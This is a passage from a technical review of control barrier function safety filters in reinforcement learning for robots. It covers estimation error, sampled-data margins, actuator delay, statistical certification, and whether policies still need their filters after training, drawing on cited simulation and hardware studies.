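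In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested barrier filters on a simulated quadrotor. An ordinary filter, with no protection against estimation error, was unsafe in 0.1% of runs at one level of error and in 17.7% at three times that level. Filters that evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state and add a margin were still unsafe in 3.8 to 15.7% of runs at the higher level. A filter that requires safety for every possible state had no violations, but 2% of its runs timed out and each step took 45 milliseconds to compute. In simpler two-dimensional tests, filters of this kind often caused hesitation in front of the obstacle because the error left it unclear which side to pass.

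The proposed filter assumes the worst case for the part of the condition that does not involve the action, but evaluates the action's effect at the estimated state. This avoids the hesitation, and a check after each decision can confirm that the action is safe for all possible states. The filter had no violations and took 2.3 milliseconds per step. A neural network trained to replace the worst-case calculation was faster and also had no violations, but it has no proof of safety.

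The researchers tested the neural version on a four-legged robot walking past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The ordinary filter kept the robot safe in 7 of 10 trials, and the neural version kept it safe in all 10. The researchers had set the assumed error bound to cover both errors, so the test shows that the method works when the bound is right, but not how to find the bound in harder cases such as a camera in fog.

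### Between control steps

The continuous barrier condition must hold at every instant, but a digital controller checks it only once per step. Suppose the car is parked 2 metres from the wall, where h = 0. At a standstill, every action satisfies the condition, including full acceleration. After 0.1 seconds of full acceleration, the car is 2.5 centimetres past the limit and moving at 0.5 m/s, and h has fallen to −0.056.

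Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive margins that close this gap. For a control step of length Δt, one version requires

dh/dt ≥ −(η/Δt) h + ½MΔt,

where M is the fastest rate at which dh/dt could fall during the step under any available action. Over a time τ within the step, this fall can lower h by at most ½Mτ², and the extra term makes up for the loss. For the car, M is 11.25 m/s², so with η = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds the margin is 0.56 m/s. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, the required braking rises from 1.8 to 2.0 m/s².

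This margin is at most half the size of a simpler one based on how sharply the terms of the condition can vary. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a turning spacecraft, Breeden and colleagues' methods completed tasks on which an older, more cautious margin failed. But their condition can still be too strict. When the car is parked with h below 0.56 metres, no action satisfies the condition, although staying parked is safe, because the bound M allows for full acceleration even if the controller would not accelerate.

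How much this matters depends on the step length. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) argues that at high sampling rates, violations between steps can be inconsequential and sometimes too small to detect. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the parked car's h would fall only to −0.0006 before the next check.

A fast controller can still fail if the trajectory keeps returning to states where the action has no effect on h. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a simulation with steps of 0.001 seconds. In such a state, the filter passes the policy's action through unchanged, then overcorrects at the next step. The commands chattered between −3.20 and 2.04, although the policy's output was a constant −0.1, and the system eventually left its safe set. A small real quadrotor with steps of 0.167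 seconds did the same while descending toward the floor.

Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies on the quadrotor. The first pulls the action toward a known safe one in states where L_g h is close to zero. The second rotates the safe set so that the trajectory reaches those states only where the policy is harmless. The third replaces the curved safe set with a flat-sided one on which L_g h is never zero. All three kept the quadrotor inside the original set, although the flat-sided version excluded a large part of it. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barrier functions and derives an upper limit on the step length.

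With a backup barrier function, the controller's prediction can account for each action being held until the next step. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) does this by simulating a backup controller that updates only once per step.

### When the hardware differs from the model

A correct command can fail to keep the car safe if it arrives late. If the car is accelerating at 5 m/s² and a braking command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes, h falls from 5.5 to 3.2 metres during that delay. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) reports that delays and other errors in carrying out the correction can destabilise even a machine that is stable when the filter is inactive.

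Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested their trained policies under several changes without giving the filter any information about them. The table shows the share of episodes in which the quadrotor broke a protected limit during the task of holding its position in three dimensions. All the methods use soft actor-critic.

| Method, from Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron | No change | One-step delay | Downward force, 3% of weight | 5% heavier | 5% lighter |
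|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| No safety method | 3% | 1% | 18% | 100% | 61% |
| Penalty | 0% | 0% | 1% | 65% | 0% |
| Lagrangian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The filter withstood the delay and the downward force but failed in every episode with the heavier quadrotor. The same happened in the path-following task. The quadrotor's thrust can exceed the normal hovering level by only 10%, and the extra weight uses up half of that reserve. The penalty-trained policy did better than the filtered one in both mass tests, perhaps because it had learned to stay farther from the limits.

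To test whether the Koopman model caused the violations, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron replaced it with the simulator's own equations of motion, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. With one exception, the results hardly changed. The heavier quadrotor still broke the altitude limit in every episode, and a one-step delay still led to violations in 93% and 100% of episodes on the cart-pole tasks. The exception was the lighter quadrotor holding its position, where the share of unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%, so the learned model caused most of those failures.

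They conclude that the other failures came from the changes themselves and the limited thrust. However, the replacement model still assumed the normal mass, so the test does not show what a filter that knew the true mass could have done. Another of their experiments suggests it could have done much better. With margins two to eight times as large, only 0 to 16% of the heavy episodes were unsafe, so the motors were usually strong enough to prevent a violation.

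Real machines combine several of these errors. In hardware tests in *ORN-CBF* (2025), model error and sensor noise occasionally pushed a ground robot's barrier function below zero, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions. A buffer does not help if the filter stops working. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a failure in shared power, memory, scheduling or state estimation can disable the policy and its safeguards together.

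### Certifying the complete system

A margin that covers 95% of errors at each step does little to limit the risk over a whole episode. If the risks are added up over 500 steps and two barrier conditions, limiting an episode's risk to 5% means limiting the risk for each condition to 0.005% per step. Conformal prediction, the standard method for setting such a margin, would need about 20,000 calibration samples. It also assumes that the errors in use resemble those in the calibration data, and a new policy breaks this assumption. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron relied on such an argument in earlier versions of their paper but later withdrew it. They also withdrew a claimed 96.8% reduction in violations, which they had measured with many episodes starting outside the limits.

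The replacement tests the finished system directly. It runs new episodes with the policy and the filter fixed, and counts the unsafe ones. If the true risk were 5%, then 200 episodes would contain 10 unsafe ones on average. The binomial distribution gives a 2.6% chance of seeing four or fewer, and a 6.2% chance of five or fewer. The test can therefore certify a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence only if no more than four of the 200 episodes are unsafe. It doesn't assume anything about the model, because any model error affects the episodes themselves.

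The same procedure can choose the margin. The designer lists several margins in advance, usually from large to small, and tests them in order, each on new episodes, until one fails. The last margin to pass is certified. An unsafe margin can be certified only if the first unsafe margin on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however long the list is.

In tests of 300 episodes each, 68 of 80 policies trained with the filter received a certificate. Each certified policy then ran for 200 more episodes, and none was unsafe more than 4% of the time. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed the test on their own and 114 passed with a filter added.

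With the certificate, the walking robot's return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the certified policies moved slowly. On the cart-pole tasks, where large margins make the constraints conflict, the procedure stopped at the first test. It succeeded with a second list of smaller margins, but using a second list raises the possible error rate from 5% to 10%.

A certificate applies to one fixed controller, so it does not cover training, later updates to the policy or a margin that continues to adapt. It covers only the harms the designer chose to count, and it holds only for the starting states and conditions in the test. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron included some disturbances by drawing one at random for each episode, and 19 of 20 quadrotor policies still passed. A 5% risk is also high for many machines. Certifying a 0.1% risk with the same confidence would take about 3,000 episodes without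 a violation. That many episodes are easy to run in simulation, where Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron did all their tests, but slow to run on real hardware.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, certify margins while the machine is operating. This is difficult because the margin affects the actions, which in turn affect the errors that the margin must cover. Their method keeps a score for each candidate margin, starting at 1. In their example, the score rises by 5% when the error stays within the margin and falls by 45% when it doesn't. If errors exceeded the margin at least 10% of the time, the score would not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that errors exceed the margin less than 10% of the time, and 62 errors in a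 row within the margin are enough to reach it.

Unlike the binomial test, this test remains valid however often the controller checks the score. But it shows only that the risk was low at some point in the past, so the controller also needs a bound on how much the risk can rise afterwards. Until a margin passes the test, the controller must use a fallback margin that is known to cover every error and always leave an admissible action. Trakas and colleagues assume that such a margin exists, but the quadrotor with little spare thrust might not have one.

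## Whether the filter can be removed after training

A filtered policy can behave safely either because it has learned to propose admissible actions or because the filter corrects every dangerous action it proposes. With the filter on, the machine moves the same way in both cases. For the car 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, a policy that proposes braking at 1.8 m/s² and a policy that proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² both end up braking at 1.8 m/s². Without the filter, the braking policy still satisfies the barrier condition at this state, while the accelerating policy hits the wall at 13 m/s less than two seconds later. Because of this action aliasing, training through a filter does not by itself favour either policy.

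### Reasons to remove a filter

One reason to remove the filter after training is to save computing power. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) train a policy with a predictive filter that plans 15 steps ahead, and they want to switch it off afterwards because its optimisation requires significant computation. Barrier filters need less computation. The quadratic program of Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron took 52 to 180 microseconds per step on one processor core. The backup filter of Yun and colleagues also ran easily within its control step, but on a data-centre graphics card that a small drone could not carry.

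Missing information is a harder problem. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs, using a barrier function h that measures the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The simulator provided this distance, but the real robot had no sensor for the shape of the stairs, so an onboard filter could not have computed h. They add that noise in the estimated state makes filters hard to use on real robots even when the sensors exist.

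### What a correction penalty can achieve in theory

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a penalty on corrections can make the filter unnecessary. Their learner maximises the reward minus βd, where β is any positive weight and d measures the difference between the policy's proposed action distribution and the one the filter returns. A policy that still needs corrections in states it visits cannot be optimal, because a policy that proposed the corrected actions itself would score higher.

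The proof assumes that the network can come arbitrarily close to the corrected policy and that training finds the optimum. It also covers only states that the policy visits, so it doesn't apply to states the machine reaches only after an unusual gust of wind. In a test on a simulated quadrotor with linear dynamics, the trained policy flew full episodes of 250 steps with the filter off, without touching the ground or tilting too far. These results average the best five of ten training runs, so they show what the training can achieve but not how reliably.

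### CBF-RL

CBF-RL trains a policy with a barrier filter and a barrier reward, then deploys the policy alone. Yang and colleagues claim that this allows "safe deployment without the need for an online safety filter".

The method works with a simplified model in which the robot sets its own velocity v, so the barrier condition is a · v ≥ b, with a = ∇h and b = −αh. During training, the closed-form projection turns each proposed velocity v into the executed velocity v_safe. The learner also receives the reward

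r = min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Both parts are zero when the proposal is admissible. Otherwise, the first part deducts the amount by which the proposal misses the barrier condition, and the second part falls toward −1 as the correction grows. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from an obstacle, with α = 1 and σ = 0.5, so it may approach at no more than 1 m/s. A proposal to move straight at the obstacle receives a reward of −1.98 at 2 m/s and −0.14 at 1.1 m/s. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply this reward by 100. The robot would then lose 14 points for the smaller violation, compared with losing 1 point for a collision and gaining 20 for a step at full speed toward the goal.

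The filter uses the continuous barrier condition, while the simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Treating h as linear over a step introduces an error. If this error is never larger than μ, Yang and colleagues prove that

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q_0) − μ/(αΔt),

where q_k is the robot's position at step k. This has the same form as the earlier bound for slack, with αΔt in place of η and μ in place of ε. As Δt shrinks, μ shrinks faster, so the last term disappears. For example, if the robot moves at up to 1 m/s, α is 1 and the gradient of h changes by at most 1 per metre, the last term is 5 centimetres for steps of 0.1 seconds and 5 millimetres for steps of 0.01 seconds. Yang and colleagues give 0.01 seconds as the typical upper limit in such simulators.

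The theorem requires a smooth h, but in the navigation task h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which is not smooth where two of them are equally near. More importantly, the theorem only covers a robot with its filter on. It justifies Yang and colleagues' use of the filter in training but guarantees nothing about the policy alone, so their claim about deploying the policy without the filter rests on experiments.

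In the navigation task, a simulated robot had to reach a random goal among random obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four versions and tested them in 1,000 new layouts.

| Training, from Yang and colleagues | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

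The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and without the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection. Adding the barrier reward removed most of this dependence, but switching off the filter still raised failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 layouts. That rate is high for a robot without inertia, since almost any sensible rule kept such robots safe in Kim's tests.

The barrier reward also accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter after training. Training with the filter as well raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The filter's contribution was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of the top speed. Without a filter, the policy trained with both the reward and the filter then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6%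 for the policy trained with the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

The hardware tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid. Its policy controlled 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second and was transferred from simulation without further training. In one test, the robot located obstacles with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them, even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. It then climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre risers, sensing them only through its own joints and movement. It also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors, as well as 30-centimetre steps on which a robot whose policy was trained without the filter and barrier reward caught its feet and stumbled.

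These tests show that the behaviour can transfer to a complicated machine. However, Yang and colleagues report no success rates for the robot, and the comparison on the high steps does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the reward. The case for removing the filter is therefore strongest for machines that cannot run one. If a filter is available, the paper's simulation results support keeping it.

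### Switching the filter off in other studies

Yun and colleagues compared their method, PS2-RL, with CBF-RL but kept CBF-RL's filter on, so their comparison does not test its claim that the filter can be removed after training. They removed the filter from PS2-RL after training a quadrotor to fly a loop that rises half a metre above a ceiling, using the policy that tracked the path best among their ten training runs. All 1,000 test episodes were safe with the filter, and none were safe without it. The unfiltered quadrotor went 0.49 metres above the ceiling on average, almost exactly as far as the reference path does, which suggests that the network was still steering along the path and only the filter kept the quadrotor below the ceiling. Removing the filter also raised the position error from 0.50 to 0.84 metres, so the policy relied on the filter for performance as well as safety.

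Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found that policies depended much less on the filter in some tasks. They tested the SAC policies trained through a barrier filter with a correction penalty, this time without the filter. The table compares these policies with ordinary SAC policies that never had a filter. A step counts as close to a limit if the executed action satisfied a barrier condition by less than the margin.

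| Task, from Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron | Steps close to a limit, filter on | Unsafe episodes, filter removed | Unsafe episodes, ordinary SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3.2% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 18.5% | 15.3% | 58.0% |
| Quadrotor in 2D, holding position | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 2.8% | 2.1% | 39.2% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, holding position | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
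| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Walker | 68.7% | 80.0% | – |
| HalfCheetah | 99.0% | 83.6% | – |

Without the filter, the policies were unsafe in at most 2.1% of episodes on average on the quadrotor tasks, and the worst single policy was unsafe in 4.0%. But ordinary SAC was also nearly safe on three of these four tasks, so they are weak evidence of what the filtered policies had learned. The fourth task, following a path in two dimensions, is better evidence, because training with the filter and penalty reduced unsafe episodes from 39.2% to 2.1% even after the filter was removed. On the cart-pole and the running and walking robots, removing the filter would be a serious mistake.

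Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies, with ten random seeds per setup, for an earlier and larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). "Run time assurance" is their term for a filter. They compared several ways of assigning penalties and four kinds of filter, two of them based on barrier conditions. They tested the policies with and without the filter, and concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it.

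### Keeping the same filter throughout

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the policy's dependence on the filter and keeps the same filter in training and in use. Two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Each robot first learns a filter by practising against an opponent that tries to make it fail, and then learns to play with that filter in place.

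Their theorem concerns exploitability, how much a policy can lose, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent best able to beat it. A perfect filter does not alter safe policies, so if two filtered policies are each the best reply to the other, neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. The theorem requires perfect filters and that both players act safely. Like the earlier theorem of Oh and colleagues, it covers the policy and filter together, not the policy alone. In simulation, the method had the highest win rate against eight other safe learning methods.

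The tests without filters are also limited because a success rate over random layouts measures safety in typical conditions, whereas such opponents look for the states in which the policy is weakest. A policy that is safe in 93% of random layouts could do much worse against one, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding a filter only after training

An engineer can also add a filter after training to a policy that has never had one. Yun and colleagues tried this with the unfiltered tracking policy that PS2-RL training had started from. The late filter kept all 1,000 episodes safe, as the theory predicts, but the quadrotor followed the loop less accurately than it did with the PS2-RL policy. Training through the filter had given that policy 41 to 45% smaller errors in position, velocity and attitude, though some of the difference may come from its additional training.

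In Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's certification test, 78 of 120 policies passed without a filter and 114 passed with one applied after training. The ordinary SAC policies improved the most. On the cart-pole, none of the ten SAC policies passed without the filter and all ten passed with it, while their average return fell only from 138 to 133. All ten SAC policies for the walking and running robots also failed without the filter and passed with it, but their return fell from 7,267 to 543 because the filter had to slow the robots down.

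However, training through the filter was not always better. On these two robots, certified policies trained through the filter earned about 1,100 on average. Policies trained with a penalty for breaking the speed limit, and given the filter only afterwards, earned 2,337. Adding the filter late may therefore reduce reward only slightly if the policy has already learned to respect the limit in some other way.

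### Why the results differ

The clearest explanation for why some policies work without the filter and others don't is whether training pushes the policy to propose admissible actions. In CBF-RL's navigation task, the two versions trained with the filter differed only in the barrier reward. When the filter was removed, the version with the reward succeeded 92.7% of the time and the version without it 38.7%. PS2-RL rewarded only tracking and passed its gradient through the filter, so nothing in training pushed inadmissible proposals back toward the admissible set. Penalizing the filter's corrections might have made the policy less dependent on the filter, but no study has tried this on the quadrotor loop. Such a penalty is not sufficient by itself, since Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron used the same one on the cart-pole and the walking robot.

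The tasks also conflict with safety to different degrees. PS2-RL's reference path goes through the ceiling, so its reward favours proposals that break the limit. The standard path for Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's three-dimensional quadrotor exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps, so they scaled the path down before training until it no longer did. In CBF-RL's navigation task, a collision never helps the robot reach its goal.

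A task with such a conflict keeps the policy near the boundary, where a small error in a proposed action is enough to cause a violation. This fits the results for the walking and running robots, which operated close to their speed limit most of the time and were rarely safe without the filter. The cart-pole fits less well, since it was close to a limit on only 3.2% of steps while balancing, yet 29.5% of its episodes were unsafe without the filter. A single violation makes an episode unsafe, so the filter can still be necessary even if it rarely acts.

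These explanations are inferences from studies that used different robots, filters and learning algorithms. A direct test would train PS2-RL's quadrotor with and without a correction penalty, on one loop that crosses the ceiling and one that stays below it, and then fly all four policies without the filter. An engineer can also measure how much a particular robot's policy depends on the filter before removing it. As Pfrommer and colleagues point out, the size of the correction can be calculated at any state, so a simulation can show where the policy still needs the filter.
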